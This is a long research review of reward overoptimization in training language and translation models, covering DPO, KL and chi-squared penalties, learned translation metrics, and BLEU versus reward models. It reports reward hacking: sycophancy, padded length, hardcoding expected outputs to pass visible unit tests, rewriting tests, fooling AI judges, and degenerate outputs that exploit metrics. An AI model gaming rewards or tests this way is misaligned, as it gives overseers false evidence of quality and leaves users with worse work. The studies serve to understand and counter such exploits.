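Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to comparisons that leave much of the policy undetermined. Suppose the reference policy gives replies A, B and C probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and in the only comparison a judge preferred A to B. A policy with probabilities of 10%, 1% and 89% fits that comparison very well, because it makes A ten times as likely as B. But it usually writes C, which no judge has seen. The loss cannot prevent this because it depends only on the ratio between A and B.

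Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy at predicting pairwise preferences had no visible relation to the win rate either.

### Length, flattery and formatting

The curves show when quality falls but not what the policy has learned to do. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking lists the most common exploits as long answers, agreement with the user, exaggerated politeness and impressive-looking formatting. These tend to accompany good answers in the comparison data, and they are easier for a model to produce than better reasoning. The survey also describes exploits that require more ability, such as made-up reasoning that leads to a correct final answer, text aimed at the weaknesses of an AI judge, and programs that rewrite their own tests.

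Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, give figures for three of these exploits. They took models after supervised fine-tuning and trained them with reinforcement learning, with and without a KL penalty. The sycophancy test checks whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. In the coding test, a model could game the visible unit tests, for example by hardcoding the expected outputs. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

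| | Fine-tuned only | Reinforcement learning | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 |
| Length of summaries, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 |
| Word overlap with reference summaries | 22.8 | 24.1 | 23.5 |
| Gaming of visible tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% |
| Success on hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% |

Reinforcement learning made the models more useful, at least by these measures, but the exploits also grew. The penalty removed about 40% of the added sycophancy and a quarter of the added helpfulness, which seems a reasonable tradeoff. The tradeoff was worse in the coding test, where the penalty removed a quarter of the added gaming but more than 40% of the improvement on hidden tests.

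Correcting for one exploit doesn't prevent overoptimization. Rafailov and colleagues still saw it after they added a penalty for length. They also found that smaller models and models with tight KL budgets relied more on length. They suggest that a policy with little room to change exploits the simplest features first.

### Why a small average error is not enough

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that optimization does limited harm if the reward model's average error on ordinary replies is small enough. But for any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions still allow the optimized policy to do very badly, even with penalties that keep it near its starting point.

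*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a model simple enough to calculate by hand. Good replies have a true reward of 0 and bad ones −1, but the judge that supplies the training reward gives good replies 0 and bad ones 1. If the starting policy writes bad replies 1% of the time, the judge's mean squared error is only 0.04. Training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(s × score) and rescales, where s is the optimization pressure, the inverse of β in the DPO formula.

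| Pressure s | Share of bad replies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 8 | 97% |

Bad replies become the majority when s passes 4.6. If the starting policy wrote them only 0.1% of the time, the judge's average error would be ten times smaller, but they would still become the majority once s passed 6.9. Making bad replies rarer reduces the average error proportionally, but only logarithmically increases the pressure needed to make them the majority.

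Their general result bounds the loss from optimizing the wrong reward by the product of s/2, the variance of the reward's error on the labeled replies, and a coverage factor. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between a reply's probability after optimization and its probability in the labeled sample, taken over every policy on a path between the one that the flawed reward produces and the one that the true reward would produce. Because the bound multiplies the variance by this ratio, even a tiny variance doesn't guarantee a small loss when the ratio is huge.

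They tested this on trivia questions in which the user states a wrong belief. The starting model gave the user's wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Optimizing at s = 4 against a judge instructed to reward agreement raised that rate to 37.7%. The researchers then corrected the judge with true labels. When they labeled 256 answers drawn from the starting model, nearly all were correct, so there was little to learn from them, and the error rate stayed above 33%. They also labeled answers that would become common under some reward close to the judge's. Half of these were wrong, and 256 labels reduced the error rate to 2.1%.

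A second experiment used a less artificial task, writing clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded notes that recorded vital signs, and a policy could exploit this by inventing them. When eight notes from the starting model were used to correct the judge, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training. With eight notes chosen by the new method, the share fell to 1.0%. A language model rather than a physician decided which vital signs were invented.

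Best-of-n has a similar limit. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that it degrades once n passes a threshold that depends on the reward model's error. They also prove that, in the worst case, every method that samples from a starting policy and scores the results falls short of a good policy by at least a quarter of the reward model's typical error times √C, where C measures how rarely the starting policy writes what the good policy writes. If the good policy always gives a reply that the starting policy gives 1% of the time, C is 100. With a typical error of 0.1, the worst-case shortfall is then at least 0.25 on a reward scale of 0 to 1.

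As mentioned earlier, a perfectly accurate reward model can do worse than a less accurate one under reinforcement learning. In an experiment in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, a perfectly accurate model gave most replies nearly the same score, so the policy could learn little from the differences.

### When a KL penalty helps

The usual defense is to penalize KL divergence from the starting policy. This penalty is also a distance to earlier behavior, and like other distances it may measure the wrong thing. It can discourage a harmless change far more than a harmful one. Suppose a model writes "color" 99% of the time and "colour" 1% of the time. A policy that always writes "colour" diverges from it by 4.6 nats each time the word occurs. Raising the probability of a flattering wrong answer from 3.1% to 37.7% on a single question adds only 0.67 nats, about the same as best-of-4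 sampling.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty acted like stopping training early. Policies trained with and without it reached the same gold reward at each KL divergence, so the penalty affected gold reward only by changing the divergence at which training ended. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

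In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They find that whether a KL penalty can work in principle depends on how common extreme errors are. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential decay, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

Suppose a policy learns to produce, with probability 10/t, replies that the reward model overrates by t. Its average proxy reward rises by about 10 for any t, with no change in true quality. In the table, the heavy-tailed case assumes that the starting policy produces an error of at least t with probability 1/t³. The light-tailed case assumes that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The last column instead uses the *chi-squared divergence*, which sums P²/Q over all replies and subtracts 1.

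| Error t | Share of such replies | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | about 500 | about 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | about 5,000 | about 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | about 50,000 | about 1,000,000 |

When the error in the proxy reward has heavy tails, more extreme exploits require less KL divergence from the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while being no better than the starting policy. This is impossible when the tails are light. If the error is also independent of the true reward, which has no upper limit in their model, loosening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without bound.

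Real reward models seem to fall into the safe case. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would move 13 nats from Llama 2 and gain less than 0.03 in reward.

By that theorem, light-tailed and independent errors would not produce the hump that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were probably not independent of quality, so that the replies the proxy overrated most were also worse. Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can cancel the benefit of optimization. For example, if a reward model is accurate on very good and very bad replies but noisy on mediocre ones, the highest scores go to mediocre replies whose errors happen to raise their scores. They also suggest that OpenAI's reward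 models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

The penalty can also fail when data is limited. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that a policy can stay close to its starting point and still favor poor replies if the comparisons include those replies so rarely that they look good by chance.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, conclude that the KL divergence is too weak a penalty and replace it with one based on the chi-squared divergence. As the table shows, the chi-squared penalty for rare exploits grows as they become more extreme. C equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of the good policy from the starting one, so penalizing this divergence keeps the policy where the reward model's average error is still informative. The algorithm in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* applies the same penalty when it selects among sampled replies.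 On grade-school math problems, its accuracy held steady as the number of samples grew, while best-of-n's accuracy eventually fell. But a stronger penalty also makes it harder to adopt good replies that the starting policy rarely writes.

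## Machine translation: six quality scores under one optimizer

Most of the experiments so far used different tasks and optimizers for distances and for reward models, which makes their results hard to compare. Machine translation allows a closer comparison. Its test sets pair each source sentence with a human translation, called the *reference*, and researchers have built many automatic scores for comparing a system's output with the reference. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tuned the same translation models on six of these scores with the same method, and found that tuning on two of them ruined the models.

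### From shared words to predicted ratings

*BLEU*, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues published in 2002, counts shared words and phrases. Let p₁ be the share of the translation's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to p₄. If the translation has c words and the reference has r,

BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4), where B = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

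The factor B penalizes translations that are too short, and a repeated word counts only as often as the reference contains it.

Suppose the reference is "The committee will publish its report on Friday" and the translation has "a report" instead of "its report". Then 7 of 8 words match, as do 5 of 7 two-word sequences, 3 of 6 three-word sequences and 1 of 5 four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 0.0625 and its fourth root is 0.5, or 50 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. A translation with "no report" also scores 50, although it reverses the meaning. "The panel's findings come out on Friday" scores 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Researchers usually pool the counts over a whole test set, which makes such zeros rare.

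*BERTScore* gives credit for inexact matches. The language model BERT turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word's meaning and context. BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities.

*BARTScore* measures the probability that BART, a text-generating model, assigns to one text given another. For translations into English, Yan and colleagues compared the output with the reference. For translations into other languages, they measured the probability of the output given the source sentence, without using a reference.

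BLEURT, COMET and UniTE are networks trained to predict human ratings. BLEURT takes the translation and the reference as input, and COMET also takes the source. Yan and colleagues tested UniTE both with and without the source.

BLEU is a distance objective, since copying the reference earns the highest possible score. Copying is not guaranteed to do so under the last three scores, so they are closer to reward models that take an exemplar as one of their inputs.

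### Tuning on each score in turn

Yan and colleagues first trained each translation model to predict the references token by token, and kept the version with the best BLEU on a validation set. They then tuned it by *minimum risk training*. For each source sentence, the model proposes 12 candidate translations. Training raises the average score of the candidates, weighted by the model's probabilities:

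average score = Σ P(candidate) · score(candidate, reference)

If three candidates have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, the probability-weighted average score is 0.62. Only the second candidate scores above the average, so training makes it more likely and the other two less likely.

The table shows how tuning changed each score for English-to-German translation, at the step where the tuned score peaked. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

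| Tuned on | Steps | BLEU | BERTScore | BARTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE, no source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | 100 | +1% | +1% | 0% | +1% | +5% | +4% |
| BARTScore | 1,950 | −100% | −177% | +92% | −80% | −574% | −397% |
| BLEURT | 5,750 | −100% | −107% | −20% | +15% | −435% | −423% |
| COMET | 550 | −15% | −3% | −1% | +2% | +13% | +11% |
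| UniTE, no source | 400 | −32% | −12% | −3% | 0% | +3% | +19% |
| UniTE, with source | 600 | −39% | −15% | −4% | −2% | −4% | +22% |

Tuning on BERTScore left the other scores stable or slightly better. Tuning on BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by 15% but ruined the model's translations. On the 3,003 test sentences, the tuned model produced one German text 689 times and a version that differed only in one capital letter 386 times. The text is a hotel review that praises the location and the staff twice, in different words, and twice uses a garbled word for "helpful".

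BLEURT scores mostly fall between 0 and 1. The review scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against the reference "a" and 0.83 against an English sentence about sunshine. Yan and colleagues call such a text a *universal translation*, because it gets a high score whatever the reference is. BARTScore had universal translations too. When Yan and colleagues tuned a German-to-English model on it, the most common outputs were "Mallorca!" repeated many times.

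No single text could score well under BLEU against every possible reference, because no sentence shares most of its phrases with all of them. A neural metric that takes the reference as input can still learn to give it very little weight.

### Does matching protect a policy?

It's tempting to conclude that matching a reference is safe and predicting human ratings is not. But BARTScore collapsed without any human ratings. The missing reference can't be the whole explanation either, since BARTScore did compare the output with a reference from German to English, where BLEU still fell by almost 100%. COMET and UniTE, which do predict human ratings, did not collapse in any of the six language directions. And BLEURT itself behaved well whenever the target language was English:

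| Direction | Steps to BLEURT's peak | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 100 | +0.4% | −1% | +3% |
| Finnish to English | 250 | +0.3% | −4% | +1% |
| Chinese to English | 550 | +1.7% | −7% | +12% |
| English to Finnish | 1,400 | +2.2% | −51% | −8% |
| English to Chinese | 3,500 | +29% | −97% | −349% |
| English to German | 5,750 | +15% | −100% | −435% |

BLEU loss was strongly correlated with the length of the run. Across all scores and directions, every run that peaked after more than 1,000 steps lost at least half its BLEU, and no run that peaked by step 800 lost more than 39%. The amount of optimization therefore varied even though the optimizer was the same. Longer runs may have caused the collapses, or a score with an exploit may keep rising for longer. An early peak shows that this optimizer had stopped finding higher scores, but higher scores may still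 exist.

A fall in BLEU can also be harmless, because a good paraphrase shares fewer phrases with the reference. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) used BLEURT to tune models that translate into English from four languages. BLEU fell for three of the languages, by 8 points for Japanese. Human raters compared the tuned models with the originals for those three. The tuned model covered more of the meaning in 23% of comparisons and less in 17%, and the rest were ties. It was more accurate in 24% and less accurate in 22%, and there was no difference in fluency. The raters saw only 50 sentences per language, so the results suggest a small improvement at best, but certainly no collapse. Yan and colleagues used no human raters, so it's unclear whether the 15% drop in BLEU from COMET tuning reflected a loss of quality.

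BLEU's own row in the table is almost uninformative because BLEU had no room to rise. The starting model already had the best BLEU, and the best step for tuning on BLEU was step 0. In the other translation directions, BLEU rose by at most 1%. This is partly because the candidates are so similar. Shu and colleagues point out that the most probable translations of a sentence differ in only a few phrases and often have the same BLEU, which leaves few differences in score for training to use.

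Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, ran a comparison in which BLEU could rise. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, using BLEU, COMETKiwi or the sum of the two as the reward. COMETKiwi is a relative of COMET that takes only the source and the translation as input, which makes it a reward model in the full sense. These are the results from English to Chinese:

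| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 |
| BLEU | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 |
| Sum of both | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 |

BLEU rose by 9 points without a collapse, though the other two scores barely improved. From Chinese to English, training on BLEU raised BLEU by 5 points but lowered COMETKiwi by 3. Training on the sum did best overall, and even reached a slightly higher BLEU than training on BLEU alone. These results came from one pass over 13,130 examples, which is modest optimization. Earlier systems trained on word overlap did lose fluency, so BLEU can be exploited too. Researchers have since also used BLEU as a reward for chat models.

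Matching also limits a system to the quality of the reference, and good systems have reached that limit. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) looked at annual contests in which experts mark errors in each system's translations and in the human references. The reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. Across the three years, between 19% and 87% of reference passages contained at least one marked error, depending on the pair.

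### Causes and repairs

Yan and colleagues trace the hotel review to the training data. The English-German corpus contains many reviews with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable". Minimum risk training can reward a text only if it appears among the 12 candidates, and frequent kinds of text are more likely to be among them. BLEURT's training data also comes partly from translation corpora, and its developers enlarged that data automatically, which may have led the network to score such text too highly.

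They say BARTScore failed because it rewards text to which a language model assigns high probability, and repetitive text is highly probable. A variant that measured only the probability of the reference given the translation failed to penalize certain endings added to a correct translation.

Both explanations are plausible, but Yan and colleagues did not test either, for example by retraining without the reviews. The reviews also can't explain the collapse into Chinese, because that model was trained on a different corpus.

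The first repair adds back the loss from ordinary training on the references. When BLEURT had 40% or 60% of the weight, the collapse disappeared, the scores based on human ratings rose, and BLEU and BERTScore held steady.

The second repair tunes on two scores at once. Combining BLEURT with BERTScore prevented the collapse, as expected if word matching anchors the model. But combining BLEURT with COMET also worked, although both are networks that predict human ratings. COMET and UniTE rose by about 14.5%, more than when COMET was the only target. The hotel review presumably scored badly on COMET, and an exploit only works if it scores well on both networks. With either combination, the outputs were again as varied as the references.

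### Related scores rise together

This protection depends on the two scores having different flaws. COMET and UniTE build on the same pretrained language model, and tuning on one usually raised the other. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a flaw that all the scores share.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, measured how misleading related scores can be. They used *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, which resembles best-of-N sampling. The model writes 20 candidates, and the program scores each one using the others as references, then keeps the one with the highest average. In English-to-Chinese translation, selecting by COMET raised COMET from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered BLEU from 44.5 to 40.2.

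For individual sentences where selection by COMET left the overlap with the reference unchanged, the COMET score still rose by almost 2 points on average. Between ordinary systems, a gap that large would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time. Selecting by BLEURT also inflated COMET, though less. The inflation also appeared when Pombal and colleagues compared COMET with human ratings. The common precaution of tuning on one learned score and testing on a related one therefore gives limited protection against this inflation.

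*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) reports that larger pools of candidates generally improve translations but also give the selection more chances to exploit the score. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), who organize the main annual translation contest, warn that their automatic ranking may favor systems that use such scores to select outputs, and say that human evaluation will replace it.

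### Larger models and newer scores

Newer learned scores can also be exploited. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model without references, using MetricX, a leading learned score, as the reward. The share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 8% to 92%, despite a small KL penalty. A BLEU variant fell from 15.7 to 1.5 for translations out of seven test languages, and from 18.8 to 3.3 for translations into them.

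In one example, the task was to translate an English sentence into Chinese. On MetricX's scale of −25 to 0, a Korean translation scored −2.4 and an English paraphrase scored −3.1. Kim and colleagues found a similar weakness by changing the references instead of the outputs. Replacing a reference with one in another language lowered MetricX by 0.8 points on average, while adding typos lowered it by 8.1. MetricX hardly measures which language a text is in, and the policy exploited this.

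A much smaller model learned a stranger exploit, writing its translation twice in every output. MetricX can score a translation with or without a reference, and any reference is part of the same input text as the translation, so the second copy apparently served as a perfectly matching reference.

The researchers fixed these problems one at a time. They first added a language detector that gives any output in the wrong language the lowest possible reward. With that check alone, the outputs were in the right language but too long, averaging 79 tokens against the references' 62. They then added a term that rewards translations whose words align with those of the source, which brought the average down to 65. The BLEU variant then rose above its starting level, to 18.1 and 20.9. In a blind comparison of translations from Azerbaijani to Portuguese, people preferred the new model's in 42% of cases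 and the original's in about 24%. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and about 10%.

A reward model can also be a poor training target despite near-perfect accuracy. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one to tell GPT-4o's subtitle translations from those of a weaker model, and it was right 99.5% of the time. When they froze it and used it to train the weaker model, the reward kept rising, but the model began to produce translations for lines that were not in the source. GPT-4o, as judge, rated the result 3.26 out of about 4, below the 3.46 for plain supervised fine-tuning. Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs raised the rating to 3.68, though a second round lowered it to 3.53.

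Mixed rewards are now common. For example, *PEGRL* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds COMETKiwi to a word-overlap score and penalizes endless or repetitive output.

### Two fields that rarely cite each other

A translation score and a reward model do the same job, but Gehrmann argues that researchers have developed the two separately and repeated the same mistakes, such as rewarding features that merely accompany good text. In a sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other. The 2022 InstructGPT paper, which helped make reward models standard for chatbots, did not cite the earlier work on training text generators with metrics.

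Gehrmann also tested a machine translation metric, COMETKiwi, on difficult translation pairs from a reward-model benchmark, where the task is to pick the translation that human raters scored higher. The benchmark's creators had concluded that reward models need more sophisticated methods for such pairs, but they had not tried any translation metric. COMETKiwi, which has 550 million parameters, picked correctly 86% of the time for English to Chinese, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, and 68% of the time for English to German, compared with 61%. GPT-4o did better on translations into English, scoring 71% and 77% for the two source languages, while COMETKiwi scored 59% for both. The specialized metric is therefore a useful baseline but not a general replacement.

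## Instruction following: overlap with a reference answer against a reward model

One would expect word overlap to be a worse target for a chatbot than for a translation system, because two good poems about autumn may share almost no words, unlike two good translations of the same sentence. Two recent studies tested this by training small language models on BLEU and on a reward model. Training on BLEU worked almost as well as training on the reward model in one study, but worse than ordinary supervised fine-tuning in the other.

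### Predicting which answer people prefer

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) began with 889 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and pick the better one. The researchers had other language models write reference answers, then predicted that users would pick the answer with the higher BLEU score against these references.

| Prediction rule | Agreement with users |
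|---|---|
| BLEU, reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Pick the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model. Length alone predicts a lot, but BLEU with five references beats it by 9 points, and the reward models beat it by about 12.

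BLEU can reflect more than style. One user asked for the world population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. The better answer had a higher BLEU score because it shared the figure of 6.1 billion and the two language headings with the reference.

Overlap with a weak model's references did worse here than picking the longer answer. Gemini is a strong model, but its references also did poorly. They were 4.5 times as long as the answers, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across the models that wrote references, agreement fell as the length mismatch grew, with a correlation of −0.78. Chang and colleagues suspect that the many unmatched phrases obscure the difference between the two answers.

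BLEU's penalty for short texts suggests another reason, which is that BLEU mostly measures length when the reference is very long. Against a 450-word reference, the penalty multiplies the score of a 100-word answer by 0.030 and that of a 120-word answer by 0.064, so the longer answer scores about twice as high for the same share of matching phrases. Against a 160-word reference, the factors are 0.55 and 0.72.

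In a larger sample of 18,219 conversations, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because equivalent answers, such as "1/2" and "0.5", can look different. Even software written for such comparisons makes mistakes. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 answers to reasoning problems, half of them correct. A widely used rule-based program, given the reference answer, judged 67% of them correctly, while the best language model judged 96% correctly.

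### Training on BLEU

Chang and colleagues started with 50,000 prompts with reference answers, most of them related to writing, and kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU. They trained the model on these with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several replies to each prompt, here eight, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The reward was either BLEU or the score of the smaller reward model. The table gives averages over four chat benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

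| Model | Before | Fine-tuning, one pass | Fine-tuning, 1,250 steps | BLEU | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU was within 2.4 points of the reward model on both Qwen models and slightly ahead on Llama. Random rewards added only 1 point on the larger Qwen model and lowered the smaller one's score by 4.3 points, so reinforcement learning by itself did not produce the gains.

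The evidence that BLEU beats supervised fine-tuning on the Qwen models is weaker. The reinforcement learning runs took 1,250 steps, many more than one pass of fine-tuning. When the researchers also ran fine-tuning for 1,250 steps, it beat BLEU on both Qwen models. Imitating the references therefore worked at least as well as rewarding overlap with them.

Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model without knowing which reward had produced which. One rated the BLEU answer as good or better in 67.5% of cases. The other did so in 52.5% and preferred the reward model's answer in the remaining 47.5%. They agreed only moderately, even when both had a clear preference. The sample rules out a large gap between the two rewards but not a small one.

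The BLEU-trained model also did well on factual accuracy. An automatic checker split each answer into claims and searched the web for support. On history questions, the BLEU-trained model scored 54.2 and the model trained with the reward model scored 50.5. On a set of long factual answers they scored 89.0 and 87.0, and on questions about current facts they were level. However, the checker does not measure whether the model answered the question correctly. One BLEU-trained answer named Kane Tanaka, who died in 2022, as the oldest living person in October 2023. It still got credit for separate claims that she had lived through each world war.

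### What makes a good reference

Chang and colleagues repeated the BLEU training on the 1,000 hardest prompts, changing only the references. The reward model scored 44.1 on the same prompts.

| References | Average after training Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|
| Original dataset | 45.3 |
| Five sources combined | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
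| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

People wrote nearly half of the original dataset's references, and language models wrote the rest. The model learned almost nothing from Gemini's references, although Gemini ranked first among chat models at the time. References from a small Llama model worked slightly better than those from DeepSeek-V3, a far stronger model.

Length may again explain Gemini's result. Its references averaged 670 tokens, but replies during training were capped at 512, so the policy often could not match their length. Nobody tested this by asking Gemini for shorter references. Across the five single-model sources, agreement with users correlated only weakly (0.34) with the trained model's quality. Averaging BLEU with the reward model's score predicted users' choices better than either alone, but training on that average gave 43.9, slightly less than training on BLEU alone.

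A reference is more useful when the method of comparing texts is better. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models judge pairs of answers. The judges agreed with people 73.7% of the time without a reference, and 79.1% of the time with a GPT-4o reference and instructions for using it. Telling the judges to pick the answer closer to the reference gave 77.7%, so closeness to a good exemplar provides most of the benefit if the judge compares meaning. Models trained with this kind of judge matched those trained with a strong reward model, and the researchers found the judge more effective for training than BLEU or BERTScore.

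### Keywords in order

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, kept rule-based comparison but applied it to selected words. Their method, RLVRR, uses a language model before training to list the key points that an answer must cover. For each key point, it picks keywords from the reference, about 15% of the text in total. During training, a program finds those keywords in the policy's reply and computes

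score = (length of the longest common subsequence) / (number of keyword matches in the reference or the reply, whichever is larger)

A common subsequence is a series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, possibly with other words in between. The content reward is the average score over the key points.

Suppose the question is how to make bread, and the reference's keywords for one key point are *knead, rise, shape, bake*, in that order. The last column shows a simpler score, the share of keywords that appear anywhere in the reply.

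| Keywords in the reply | Common subsequence | Larger count | Score | Simple share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knead, rise, shape, bake | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| knead, bake | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| shape, knead, bake, rise | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All four in order, three times over | 4 | 12 | 0.33 | 1 |
| None ("work the dough, let it double…") | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The formula penalizes wrong order and repetition, which the simple rule ignores. It still gives no credit for a good paraphrase, though with several references it uses the best match for each key point. It also ignores the words between keywords, so "never knead the dough" counts as a match for *knead*.

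The reward also includes a style score. The language model writes a few short programs that test whether a reply resembles the reference in length, headings, lists and similar features, and gives each program a weight. The total reward is the average of the content and style scores.

Jiang and colleagues trained on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts, with references by GPT-4o-mini. These are averages over five instruction-following benchmarks:

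| Starting model | Before | Fine-tuning | BLEU | Reward model | Keywords and style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6 | 26.7 | 23.8 | 28.8 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.6 | 36.3 | 31.6 | 37.3 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.9 | 43.1 | 39.4 | 44.3 | 46.3 |

Training on BLEU scored lower than supervised fine-tuning in every comparison, and it made the Llama model, which had already learned to follow instructions, worse than it was before. Training on keywords and style scored 2 to 2.5 points higher than training on the reward model.

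On the smallest model, the full method scored 31.1, and both parts of its reward contributed. Keywords alone scored 28.3, about the same as the reward model, and style alone scored 18.1. Choosing the keywords at random lowered the full method's score to 27.0, which was still above BLEU. The scores also depended on the references. With references and keywords from Llama3-70B-Instruct, the method scored 28.9, and the score for fine-tuning fell from 26.7 to 24.8 when it used that model's answers.

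Replacing the formula with the share of keywords included lowered the score to 17.8. The policy had learned to write very long replies, because every extra sentence was another chance to include a keyword and length was not penalized. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback (2026)* describes the same exploit in models that write critiques. When the reward was the share of a human's criticisms that the model also made, the model wrote far too many criticisms. A measure that also accounted for surplus critiques worked for a while, but later in training the model began repeating identical ones.

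### Why the two studies disagree about BLEU

Part of the disagreement comes from how long the fine-tuning lasted. Jiang and colleagues made three passes over 10,000 examples, so their model processed 30,000 in total. Chang and colleagues' model processed only 5,000 in their main comparison, but 40,000 in the 1,250-step version. If we use the longer version, fine-tuning beats BLEU on the Qwen models in both studies.

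It is still unclear why the gap between BLEU and the reward model was larger in the second study than in the first. On the two Qwen models, the average gap was 1.3 and 2.4 points in the first study and 5.7 and 5.0 in the second. These gaps are not strictly comparable because the averages cover different benchmarks. But the choice of benchmarks can't fully explain the difference, because the gap also grew on Arena-Hard, one of two benchmarks that both studies used with GPT-4.1-mini as judge. On Arena-Hard, the larger Qwen model scored 29.3 with BLEU and 29.8 with the reward model in the first study, and 44.1 and 53.5 in the second.

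Prompt selection is a better candidate. When Chang and colleagues trained with BLEU, the 1,000 hardest prompts gave a score of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for random prompts and 33.4 for the easiest, which was slightly below the untrained model. Jiang and colleagues used random prompts. A loss of 4.6 points would be enough to explain the larger gap if the reward model loses less. That seems plausible, because the Qwen models trained with the reward model did about equally well whether BLEU or the reward model had picked the hard prompts. However, nobody tested training with the reward model on random prompts in the first study or repeated the second study with hard prompts.

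The evidence on references is also incomplete. In the first study, BLEU lost 2.4 to 10.7 points when the original references were replaced with those of a single language model, but the study did not include GPT-4o-mini. Jiang and colleagues estimate that their additional GPT-4o-mini references averaged 652 tokens, nearly as long as Gemini's, though they allowed replies of up to 1,024 tokens. They also used a newer reward model, which ranked first on a standard benchmark at the time. Neither study isolated the effect of the choice of reward model.

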